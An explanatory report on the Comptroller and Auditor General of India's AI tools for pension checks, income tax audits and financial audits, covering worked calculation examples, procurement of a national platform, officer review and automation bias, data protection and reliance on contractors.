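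Under the Central Civil Services (Pension) Rules, 2021, an employee with at least ten years of qualifying service gets a pension of half the last basic pay, or half the average over the last ten months if that is higher. The nurse's pension is therefore ₹30,000 a month whether she has 28 years of service or 26.

The gap does affect her gratuity, a lump sum paid at retirement. It is a quarter of a month's pay for each completed half-year of service, up to 16.5 months' pay and at most ₹25 lakh. "Pay" here includes dearness allowance, which compensates for inflation and was 58 per cent of basic pay for central staff at the end of 2025. If her state pays the same rate, her monthly pay with the allowance is ₹94,800, and a quarter of that is ₹23,700. She would get ₹13.272 lakh for 56 half-years and ₹12.324 lakh for 52, so the missing entries could reduce her gratuity by ₹94,800.

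AI-PARAS should report the gap and leave the amount open, because the amount depends on why the two years are blank. If the nurse worked in another district and a clerk there never forwarded the pages, the pay bills for those months will show her salary, and all 28 years count. If she took unpaid leave for private reasons, the two years generally do not count. An unauthorised absence can sometimes also cancel the service before it, which would leave her with 15 years and a gratuity of ₹7.11 lakh.

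### Different rules and poor scans

The same gap can cost far more in Kerala, which gives a full pension only after 30 years of service and reduces it in proportion for a shorter career. On the same pay, the nurse would get ₹28,000 a month (28/30 of ₹30,000) if the two years count and ₹26,000 if they do not. Over 20 years the difference is ₹4.8 lakh, before increases for inflation. A tool that applied the central rule to her would calculate ₹30,000, which is too high in either case.

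The CAG therefore wants rules that each state office can configure, and separate storage for each state's data. Somebody has to write those rules and keep the old versions. If a state raised its gratuity ceiling in January, a late proposal for someone who retired in December would still need the old ceiling.

The tool would also have to work with different states' computer systems. The CAG describes one called PEN-MAN in Andhra Pradesh. Kerala's Office of the Accountant General (A&E) has its own pension application and invited bids for changes to it in its *Tender Notice for Change Management to Pension SAI Application* (2025). Bihar's Office of the Principal Accountant General (A&E) sought a new pension portal in its *Design & Development of Pension Portal*. Financial Express reported that only six states had fully digitised their pension work by September 2025 and that the rest are to follow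 in phases.

Elsewhere the tool would depend on scans, and a service book may contain 30 years of handwriting by a dozen clerks. If a program reads each of a proposal's 40 fields with 99 per cent accuracy, and the errors are independent, about a third of proposals will contain at least one misread field. Misreading 1998 as 1993 would add five years to the nurse's service.

The tool can catch some of these mistakes by comparing the date in the service book with the one on the application form. It can also give each field a confidence score, so that an officer checks the doubtful ones. Shortlisted bidders would have to show these scores on a batch of at least 50 scanned documents. The scores help only if misread fields get low scores, and 50 documents are too few to test that for every state's forms and scripts.

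A wrong flag may send a sound pension proposal back to the department, and the retiree may then wait for weeks with neither a salary nor a full pension. An undetected overpayment costs the state money, and recovering it years later can cause hardship. An undetected underpayment may last for the rest of the pensioner's life, and if the mistake is in the last pay, it can also reduce the family pension that a widow or widower later receives. Pensioners may never find out, because they would have to redo the calculation themselves.

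A single accuracy figure would hide these differences. A tool that caught 95 of 100 overpayments but only 60 of 100 underpayments would detect 77.5 per cent of errors overall, but it would systematically favour the government. The CAG could test for this by putting both kinds of error into old proposals whose correct answers his staff already know.

### An addition that never reached the total

Tax officers examine a small minority of income tax returns. For each, the officer writes an assessment order that explains any changes to the declared income and computes the tax. The CAG's auditors check whether the officer applied the law and calculated correctly. They cannot change the order themselves, so they send any observations to the tax department, which decides whether to correct the order.

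For example, a partnership firm taxed at a flat 30 per cent might declare an income of ₹4 crore. In paragraph 7 of the order, the tax officer disallows ₹50 lakh of payments to a contractor because the firm could not show that they were for its business. The firm's income should now be ₹4.5 crore and its tax ₹1.35 crore. But the computation on the last page still uses ₹4 crore, which gives a tax of ₹1.2 crore. This is ₹15 lakh too low, or about ₹17.5 lakh with the 12 per cent surcharge and 4 per cent cess that apply at this income.

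An auditor who reads the whole order carefully will probably notice the discrepancy. The tool that the CAG specified would read the return and the order, list every addition in the order with its paragraph number, and add them to the declared income. It would calculate a total of ₹4.5 crore but find ₹4 crore recorded. The difference exactly matches one addition, so that addition was probably left out. The draft observation would cite the line in the return, paragraph 7 of the order and the section of the Act so that the auditor can check them.

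The arithmetic is trivial, but the order may be hard to interpret. A tax officer may write that the payments "are liable to be disallowed" and then, two pages later, accept the firm's invoices. If the tool stops reading at the first statement, it will report an error in a correct order. The tax department may also have corrected the mistake already, or an appeal may have removed the addition. The CAG wants the tool to identify additions that were reduced or dropped on appeal, which it can do only if it has the appeal decisions. Speed also helps, because the tax department generally has only four years from the end of the financial year of the order to correct an obvious mistake.

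Comparing the return with the order will not reveal a mistake that appears in both. This happens if the tax officer never questioned the contractor's payments. To catch such mistakes, the CAG wants the tool to test returns against specific provisions of the Act, such as the limits on deductions, and to look for unusual year-to-year changes.

Audit teams could run the tool on every case, on a random sample or on a sample weighted towards risk. The proposed risk score takes account of the assessed income, the size of the tax officer's additions, any appeals, the business sector and changes between years. Scoring by the size of the additions may mislead, because a case would score higher if a careful tax officer added ₹10 crore than if a careless one added nothing. The random sample would help show whether the score has this fault.

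### Two Income-tax Acts

The Income-tax Act, 2025 replaced the 1961 Act on 1 April 2026. The CAG published his requirements five weeks later, and they cite only sections of the 1961 Act.

This causes few problems for now. The old Act still governs income from years that began before 1 April 2026, so a tax officer who assesses the partnership firm's 2025–26 income in 2027 will apply the old Act. The first regular returns under the new Act cover 2026–27 and are due from mid-2027. Auditors will see the assessment orders on those returns after that. Reassessments under the old Act may continue into the 2030s.

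The tool will therefore need both sets of rules and must choose between them by the year of the income, not the date of the order. It also cannot rely on section numbers alone. Section 37 of the 1961 Act is the general rule on business expenses, which the tax officer in the example would have applied to the contractor's payments. That rule is now in section 34 of the new Act, and the new section 37 covers costs, such as certain taxes and staff bonuses, that a business can deduct only once it has paid them. A program that looked up "section 37" without checking which Act applied could test the payments against the wrong rule.

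The change in how years are labelled could also cause errors. Under the old Act, an order for "assessment year 2026–27" concerns income earned in 2025–26. The new Act uses a single "tax year", so "tax year 2026–27" means income earned in 2026–27. If the tool always subtracts a year, it will compare orders under the new Act with the wrong return.

A programmer who knows about these changes can make them easily. Adapting a language model trained on old audit reports may take longer, because nearly all of its examples will cite the 1961 Act. The CAG's general requirement for configurable rules covers the new Act in principle, though he did not mention the Act.

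### Sixty days for a company's accounts

The Companies Act, 2013 gives the CAG 60 days from receiving the accounting firm's report on a government company to carry out a supplementary audit and comment on the accounts. The company must present the comments to shareholders at its annual general meeting, normally due within six months of the end of the financial year. For most companies the year ends on 31 March, so the meetings are due by 30 September and many of the reports reach the CAG within a few months of each other. If the comments are late, the shareholders may have to adjourn the meeting or adopt the accounts without them.

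The CAG does not have to examine every company every year. His auditors have about 2,450 central and state companies to cover, so they have to choose which ones to examine. Faster tools could let them examine more. The field office that described the Foundry also told its audit groups to use AI in supplementary audits "to enhance coverage and timeliness".

A typical check compares the balance sheet with its notes. A power company's balance sheet might show ₹300 crore of current assets and ₹250 crore of current liabilities, including ₹20 crore of loans due within a year. The company appears able to pay its bills, but a note on page 90 lists loan repayments of ₹120 crore over the next 12 months. With the missing ₹100 crore, current liabilities are ₹350 crore, more than the company's current assets. Its profit and total debt stay the same, so a check on those alone would miss the problem.

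The tool would extract the figures, find the mismatch and draft a comment that current borrowings are understated by ₹100 crore, with links to both pages. The auditor would then read the loan agreement. The accounts may be correct if, on 31 March, the company had the right to roll the loan over for at least another year and expected to do so. The tool cannot determine this without the agreement.

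Comparisons with outside data need similar care. The CAG wants to connect one of the tools to GST data from his revenue audit centre in Bengaluru. If a company reports sales of ₹900 crore but its GST returns show ₹960 crore, it may have hidden income, or it may have moved ₹60 crore of stock between its branches in different states, which is a taxable supply under GST but not a sale in the accounts.

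Comparing bodies is even harder when they present their accounts differently. Mint's *CAG charts a tech-driven overhaul of public audit, data-led reforms* reports that Deputy CAG A.M. Bajaj spoke of wide variations in templates among autonomous bodies. If one university records a ₹50 crore building grant as income at once and another spreads a similar grant over 25 years, the first will seem to have had an exceptional year. A list of outliers may therefore include many bodies that have done nothing wrong.

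The CAG opened a Centre of Excellence for Financial Audit in Hyderabad on 26 November 2025, partly to make audit methods more uniform. It covers companies, autonomous bodies and urban local bodies, and he said it would focus on faster and more efficient audits, according to The Week's *CAG Sanjay Murthy launches centre to modernise financial audits with advanced tech*. One of the planned tools would use the centre's risk models. Tools can audit accounts only once they have been prepared, and in November 2026 the CAG was still stressing that local bodies need to prepare theirs on time, Hindustan Times reported.

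### Why there are two financial tools

The CAG named three areas but specified four agents, because he split financial audit in two. The Supplementary Financial Audit Agent has the narrower task of checking documents. It would read financial statements and appropriation accounts, which compare a government's spending with the amounts the legislature approved. It would reconcile the figures, look for classification errors and breaches of accounting standards, and give the auditor observations linked to the source. The CAG described it as an extension of the income tax tool, and the two are to share a workflow.

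The Commercial Financial Audit Agent would support most of the audit cycle for companies, autonomous bodies and urban local bodies. It would keep a list of all the bodies the CAG audits, collect their accounts from sources such as the corporate affairs ministry's filing system, and store every line for comparison over several years. It would calculate risk scores from large changes, unusual ratios and persistent losses in these accounts, which would help an audit office decide what to focus on in its 60 days. It would also help prepare the CAG's comments on companies, his separate audit reports on autonomous bodies, and chapters of a general report on the finances of government companies.

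| Tool | What it reads | What it produces | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-PARAS | Service books, pay records, calculation sheets | Missing papers, wrong sums, breaches of pension rules | Officers in the accounts office |
| Income tax | Returns and assessment orders | Draft observations, risk ranking | Auditors decide whether to raise the point; the tax department decides on any correction |
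| Supplementary financial audit | Financial statements, appropriation accounts | Mismatches and draft observations | Auditors |
| Commercial financial audit | Accounts of companies, autonomous bodies and urban local bodies | Risk scores, draft comments and report chapters | One officer prepares, another approves |

The two financial tools overlap. The CAG assigned support for supplementary audits of government companies to the commercial agent, even though there is also a supplementary agent. The pilot of November 2025 also dealt with supplementary audit, so parts of it could end up in either tool. The supplementary agent could reasonably check individual sets of accounts while the commercial agent plans audits and compares companies, but the CAG has not said whether he intends this. Without a clear division, the two agents could apply different checks to the same balance sheet and give the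 auditor contradictory results.

### The officer's review

An officer must review the output of all four agents before it becomes final. For the trial demonstration, the CAG wants reviewers to be able to view, accept, change, flag or override each finding. The system must log every override and record every agent's actions so that someone can replay them later. These controls carry eight of the demonstration's 100 marks, and tracing each finding to its source carries another ten.

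In the nurse's case, an officer might open the finding about 2009 and 2010, look up the pay bills, and change the result to "service verified". The log would keep the original finding, the change, the officer's name and the time. If the nurse later complained about her gratuity, the office could see who had decided what.

A log can prove that an officer clicked "accept", but not that the officer read the service book. An officer who has to review 120 findings in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. After 50 correct findings in a row, the officer is tempted to approve the next one without opening the source.

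Research on other professions suggests this is a serious risk. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80 per cent and 20 per cent.

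Training may not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) studied 44 doctors who had all completed a course on AI. Those who saw advice from a language model with deliberate errors in some cases scored about 73 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for those whose advice had no such errors. Auditors may do better, because they can often settle a question by opening a page and adding up the figures, whereas reading a mammogram requires judgement. But they will also review far more cases than the doctors did, over months instead of a single session.

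Reviewing findings is also limited because officers see only what the tool reports. Suppose 500 of 10,000 pension proposals contain an error, and that a clerk and the tool would each catch 90 per cent of them. If both check every proposal and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss about five errors. If the clerk checks only the tool's findings, they will miss at least 50, as many as the clerk would have missed alone. The office would save time without improving accuracy. Some errors would also become systematic, because a tool that applies a rule wrongly will do so in every case.

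The Department could measure the quality of its reviews by mixing a few false findings into the officers' normal work and counting how many they reject. It would have to remove the false findings before sending any letters. If the logs show that an officer accepts 98 per cent of findings, the officer may be careless or the tool may be very good, but an officer who also accepts most of the false findings is not reviewing properly. To find errors that the tool missed, a second officer could check a random sample of unflagged proposals from scratch, without seeing the tool's output.

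## The November 2026 announcement and what a national rollout requires

CAG K. Sanjay Murthy spoke on both days of the 2026 Audit Diwas in Delhi. The CAG's *Press Release* page lists one release for each day, and neither title mentions AI. The first release announced the start of the celebrations, and the second took its title from the Prime Minister's message that audits can make governance more responsive to people's needs.

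On 16 November he mostly reviewed the past year. According to Daily Pioneer, he said his auditors had examined 8,793 accounts and issued 5,852 audit certificates. He also mentioned the 16 AI projects with start-ups, but the newspaper did not report that he called any of them ready.

He did that the next day. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that access to digital systems lets audit teams "examine full sets of transactions", and that analysing data before fieldwork has shortened the audit cycle. He also said the Department was building AI specifically for audit "rather than relying on general AI tools alone", and that the projects were "ready for pan-India rollout".

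These remarks make two separate claims, though a headline that combines them could suggest that AI is about to check every government transaction in India. The first claim is about access to data, and auditors can test a full database with ordinary queries and no AI. The second is about software the Department has developed, some of which does not test transactions at all. For example, an accounts office could use the pension tool on scanned service books without access to anyone's database.

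The first claim also depends on whether the data are available. At a press conference in Chandigarh in late November, Deputy CAG A.M. Bajaj said that auditors increasingly analyse entire datasets where these are available, Asianet Newsable reported. He also said, without that condition, that they could cover all the data "wherever we are going to audit". The CAG has reported system access for only 182 of about 2,450 government companies.

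### Which projects are ready

Neither Hindustan Times nor Asianet Newsable's *CAG Celebrates Audit Diwas Focuses on Excellence and Technology* names the projects or gives their number. According to The Tribune, the CAG's office listed financial audit, income tax audit and state employees' pensions as the areas for department-wide use in a note issued before the event. This suggests that the ready projects are probably the tools for these three areas. However, the office promised a roadmap for deploying AI in them, which does not imply that the tools were finished.

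The reports of the speech do not make clear what "ready" means, because they give no start date, budget or list of offices. It could mean that a tool has passed a trial in one or two offices, that any office may now ask for it, or that every office already has logins, trained staff and the right rules for its state.

Later news suggests much of the work was unfinished. On 23 November the CAG told a workshop for company auditors that his organisation was "developing sovereign AI platforms for audits", according to Rediff's *CAG Sanjay Murthy Calls For Stronger Audit Controls In PSUs* (2026). Asianet Newsable reported on 28 November that the CAG was still working with IIT Madras on language models. Both reports are compatible with the 17 November claim if the individual tools work but the system meant to run them nationally does not yet exist.

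Prime Minister Narendra Modi's message was more general. He wrote that new technologies could help auditors examine large volumes of financial data and spot unusual patterns, but that an audit's true value comes from professionals' experience and independent judgement. He added that the Department would have to adapt and teach its officials new skills. In the published passages, he does not promise money for this or endorse a particular tool.

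### One platform for all offices

In May 2026, the CAG of India published a call for expressions of interest, which is the most detailed public account of what national use requires. He wants a single platform with three layers. The bottom layer is the computing infrastructure, including the specialised chips that AI models need. The middle layer stores the data and provides shared services, such as OCR, document search and language models. The top layer consists of the four agents for pensions, income tax and financial audit, which must use the shared services instead of separate ones.

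Sharing the OCR program saves work. If the developers improve its reading of handwritten Tamil numerals, the pension and financial tools all benefit. Sharing also spreads mistakes, because an update that makes the program confuse 3 and 8 would affect every tool that reads scans.

The data would sit in a "lakehouse", a store that keeps scans and other raw files alongside database tables. Bhardwaj reported a plan for one in February 2026. The CAG wants it to keep earlier versions of the data. Suppose a tool compares a company's sales with its tax returns on 3 August and finds a gap of ₹60 crore, and the company files a corrected return on 10 August. The gap would not appear if the auditor reran the test on the new data, but with the old version the auditor can show that the finding was correct at the time and that the company changed its return afterwards.

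The platform would have to cover all 28 states and eight union territories. The CAG expects about 1,000 people to use it at once on a normal day and up to 20,000 at peak times. The higher figure is over 40 per cent of his staff, so he seems to expect most auditors and pension officers to use the platform routinely.

He also expects it to take in more than 10 million documents a year, or over 40,000 on each of 250 working days. Officers must review the results, which may be harder than providing the computers. If one document in 20 leads to a finding that takes 15 minutes to review, the reviews will occupy about 70 people full time. If one in five does and each review takes an hour, the reviews will occupy about 1,100. The Department can plan its staffing only if it runs a trial to measure how many documents lead to findings and how long each review takes.

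During important audit periods, the platform should be available 99.9 per cent of the time. Over the 60 days the CAG is given to comment on a company's accounts, this allows about 86 minutes of downtime. The CAG also requires the supplier to restore service within two hours of a failure, but a single two-hour outage in that period would miss the availability target. After a failure, officers should lose no more than the last 15 minutes of their work.

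He plans to build all this in four phases. The first provides the infrastructure, the data store and basic AI services. In the second, the supplier connects the four agents and officers test them. The third adds more advanced functions, such as fine-tuned models and the design tool for auditors' own agents. The fourth covers national rollout to all the state-level offices and the transfer of knowledge to the CAG's own team. Elsewhere in the call, however, he lists the agents under the first phase.

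### How the CAG will choose a supplier

An expression of interest is an early step in which companies describe their abilities without making an offer. The CAG would use the responses to write a request for proposals, the document companies bid on. He would then hold a meeting for bidders, assess their written proposals and invite the best two or three to a trial. He would open the price bids only after the trial, then combine price and quality in a final score.

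For the trial, each company gets half a day to show its platform and half a day to show one agent of its choice. It must pay its own costs and may run the demonstration on its own computers. The CAG supplies artificial or anonymised data and forbids the use of real taxpayers' or pensioners' records.

The advantage of artificial data is that the Department knows which errors it has planted. But it will have planted only errors that the designers thought of, and an artificial service book is likely to be tidier than a real one.

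Letting each company choose which agent to demonstrate is a bigger weakness. One may demonstrate a pensions agent and another an income tax agent, so the panel will have to compare performances on different tasks. The winner will then have to build three agents that the panel has never seen working.

Accuracy also has little weight in the scoring. The trial counts for 30 per cent of the technical score, and accuracy and relevance together account for 15 of the trial's 100 marks. The two therefore make up 4.5 per cent of the technical score, and less of the final score once price is included. The CAG could compensate for this by putting firm accuracy requirements in the contract.

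The process was still at its first step in June 2026. The CAG had extended the original deadline for companies to respond from 26 May to 9 June. According to his *Corrigendum No. 03 to the Expression of Interest* (2026), several companies said his written replies had not fully answered their questions, so he arranged an online meeting for 5 June.

It is unclear whether he has issued the request for proposals since then. The news list on the CAG's *Contact Us* page did not include it in late November, but tenders have a separate page. Even if he issued it in the summer, the supplier would have had very little time to win the contract, build the platform and connect the agents by December. The platform therefore probably could not support national use when the CAG called the projects ready.

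### Starting without the platform

The tools could still reach many offices without it. In a separate procurement, the CAG's *Notice Inviting Tender* (2026) of 20 May sought up to four companies to provide cloud computing and AI services for two years, with a possible third year. The contract would fix maximum prices and let the CAG place orders without running a new tender each time. The services include computers for running AI models, document search and ready-made language models, which cover most of what a pension or tax tool would need in the meantime.

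The CAG did not link this tender to the three projects, though they might use it. Bidding closed on 22 June after he extended the deadline twice, and the bids were due to be opened the next day, according to Public Services Map (2026). The outcome does not seem to be public.

The income tax tool would probably be the easiest to extend across the country, because the same Act applies in every state and one office could run the tool centrally and send the results to the others, as the Bengaluru office did with the GST returns. The financial tools could work in much the same way for companies, which follow common accounting standards. A national rollout of these tools might not require new software in the field offices.

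Pensions are harder because somebody first has to enter each state's rules and test them on old cases. The CAG could add a few states at a time, but the tool wouldn't be in national use until the last state was added.

Starting early would create extra work. The CAG does not want applications on the platform to keep separate stores of data, so developers would have to move the records from any interim tool and might have to rebuild parts of it. Officers would have to learn a new system twice. But every correction an officer makes in the interim tool would be a test case for its successor. The Department would probably learn more about a supplier's tool from a few thousand corrected pension cases from three states than it could from the half-day trial.

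### Paper records and missing accounts

A national tool is of limited use to an office with poor records. In September 2025, the CAG noted that digital maturity varies between processes as well as between departments and levels of government. For instance, a department may pay salaries electronically but keep leave records on paper. The pension tool would then have reliable figures for last pay but would depend on scanned records for length of service.

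The CAG said on 16 November that around 23 per cent of 839 state autonomous bodies, or about 190, were more than five years behind on their accounts. He also said that 59 of the bodies had not submitted even their first accounts.

A financial tool could easily make such bodies look safe. If it ranks them by unusual year-to-year changes, a body that last prepared accounts for 2018–19 has no recent change to score and may drop out of the ranking, although its missing accounts are a stronger warning than a sudden rise in travel costs. The developers can avoid this by treating late accounts as a risk in themselves and listing these bodies separately.

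The same problem could affect the CAG's audits as a whole. If data-led methods produce quick findings in well-digitised states, managers may be tempted to send more staff there, leaving less attention for the places with the worst records. His main solution for bodies with incomplete data is hybrid audits.

He described measures to reduce the arrears and to help the bodies' managers assess risks and strengthen their controls. He is also preparing a new national manual for municipal accounts with the Ministry of Housing and Urban Affairs. The manual could make cities' accounts easier to compare, which would help with the audits of municipal finances that he plans over the next three to four years. But a better manual alone will not enable a city without an accountant to produce its accounts on time.

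### Protecting taxpayers and pensioners

The platform would hold tax returns, pension papers and bank details in one place. The CAG requires all data and AI processing to stay in India, and the data may not pass through equipment abroad. This rule makes Indian law easier to enforce, but it does not protect the data from someone who steals an officer's password. If the cloud provider is a subsidiary of a foreign company, a court in the parent company's country may also order the provider to hand over data stored in India.

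India's main privacy law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, lets the state process personal data without consent when it carries out a function under a law. This probably covers both the CAG's audits and his pension work. An organisation that decides how to use personal data still has to protect them, and it remains responsible when a contractor processes them.

On 23 November the CAG urged the boards of government companies to comply with the Act and to adopt AI "carefully, with strong oversight". He has not publicly explained how the Act applies to his own platform. In the May 2026 call, he asked in general terms for compliance with the government's data protection frameworks.

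He also wants the data to be anonymous, which seems to conflict with the platform's purpose. A pension officer has to know whose pension to authorise, and auditors find duplicate payments by matching names and bank accounts. Tokenisation, one of the methods in the specification, can solve part of this problem by replacing each account number with a code, such as "K7Q2", that stays the same wherever the number occurs. If K7Q2 appears under two names in a list of scholarships, an auditor can tell, without seeing the number, that both payments went to the same account. An authorised officer can then look up the real number to investigate.

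The system has to calculate the codes with a secret key. If it used a public formula, an attacker could run every possible account number through it and see which ones produced the stolen codes. An 11-digit number has only 100 billion possibilities, which a fast computer can try within minutes. Tokenisation does little to protect scanned letters and service books, where names and other personal details can appear anywhere in the text.

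The CAG asks for encryption and intrusion detection, and the cloud tender requires companies to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they receive details of his projects. These precautions are sensible, but a single store for the whole country remains an attractive target. His own platform would face the danger he described to the company boards, that one compromised password or unpatched server could do more damage than any manual fraud.

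According to Bhardwaj, the CAG plans to audit the cyber security of government applications every year. The CAG could include his own platform in these audits, though an outside tester would be more independent than his staff. It is unclear whether he plans to do either.

### Depending on a contractor

The CAG wants one lead company to be responsible for the whole platform. That company must have an average annual IT services turnover of at least ₹1,500 crore and employ at least 50 full-time AI specialists. Most start-ups, presumably including those that worked on the 16 projects, could therefore take part only as partners or subcontractors. A large company is less likely to go bankrupt during the project, but the people who know the pilots best may have no direct contract with the CAG.

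He asks for open standards and for parts he can replace separately, to avoid being tied to one supplier. The platform must also be able to run open AI models on its own computers. His examples are Llama, Mistral and Qwen, which come from American, French and Chinese companies. So "sovereign" refers mainly to control over the data and the system, and the underlying model could still be foreign.

Open standards make it possible to change suppliers, but someone has to understand the system well enough to do it. Suppose the contractor has written 3,000 pension rules for different states, and only its staff know why some contain exceptions. The CAG would own the rules, but a new supplier might need a year to check them. The CAG could reduce this risk by having his own officers write and test the rules from the start, but the plan leaves knowledge transfer to the last phase.

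The Department also needs people who can judge the contractor's work. Officers with the IIT Madras training could take over some of the AI work that the CAG (2024) sought agency staff to do. But if contractors both build a model and monitor its performance, the CAG may learn of its failures late.

He also wants the supplier to propose an "AI Transformation Office", which would guide all the AI work under the contract and help choose further uses. The supplier knows what its technology can do, so its advice may be valuable. But it would also have an interest in recommending more AI, even where an ordinary database query would work and cost much less.

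A supplier may have other clients whom the CAG audits. Infosys, for example, built both the GST Network's system and the income tax department's filing portal. If such a company won the contract, it could be building a tool to check data from its own software for errors. The nine basic conditions for the lead company cover matters such as finances, blacklisting and litigation, but not conflicts of this kind. The CAG could add a rule on such conflicts to the request for proposals, though a strict one might exclude much of India's IT industry.

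The cloud tender splits the work among up to four companies, which should make the CAG less dependent on any one of them. But each bidder resells the services of one cloud provider, and several may offer the same one. If all four did, a failure at that provider could stop all the work.

### Using systems that audited entities run

The CAG's independence from the government depends partly on access to data that the government holds. A ministry unhappy with an audit could delay a data transfer or withdraw a login, and the law sets no fine for this. In the dispute over GST data, auditors went years without the full records. Such a refusal would do more damage to a national tool that needs new data every month than it did to an audit that needed one file.

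Remote access can also reveal what the auditors are looking for. If an auditor logs in to a company's system and opens every invoice from one supplier, the system may record each search, and the company's IT staff can read the record. They could warn the people involved before the auditor asks any questions. When auditors copy all the invoices to their own platform and search them there, the company learns only that they took a copy. This is a good argument for the shared platform, although the CAG then has to store far more sensitive data.

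Under the call, the platform could run on the National Informatics Centre's cloud, on approved commercial clouds, or on computers on the CAG's own premises. The Centre belongs to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which the CAG audits. If the CAG alone holds the encryption keys, the Centre's staff would find it hard to read the stored data, but they could still interrupt the service.

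Audited entities can also change the data before auditors see it. On 23 November the CAG said that accounts are only as reliable as the systems behind them. It matters who can edit the records, how one system feeds another, and whether the audit trail, the record of changes, has gaps. Accounting firms audit government companies, and he told these firms to test the controls in these systems and to pursue unusual transactions until they have evidence for a conclusion.

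For example, a clerk might replace a supplier's bank details with a cousin's on Monday, let a payment of ₹8 lakh go through, and restore the old details on Tuesday. If the payment table shows only the supplier's name and the amount, the payment will match a genuine invoice, and the supplier's entry will look normal by the time auditors copy the database. Testing every payment against every invoice would not reveal the theft. The auditors would need the record of changes to the bank details, and to check that the clerk could not edit that record.

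Under his Strategic Roadmap for 2026–30, the CAG also aims to intervene closer to when officials make decisions, and he is working with governments to strengthen their internal audit and risk management. This could prevent losses that an audit two years later would only record. But if his staff recommend a control to a ministry and later audit it, they may be reluctant to report that it failed. He could reduce that risk by giving the audit to an office that had no part in the advice.
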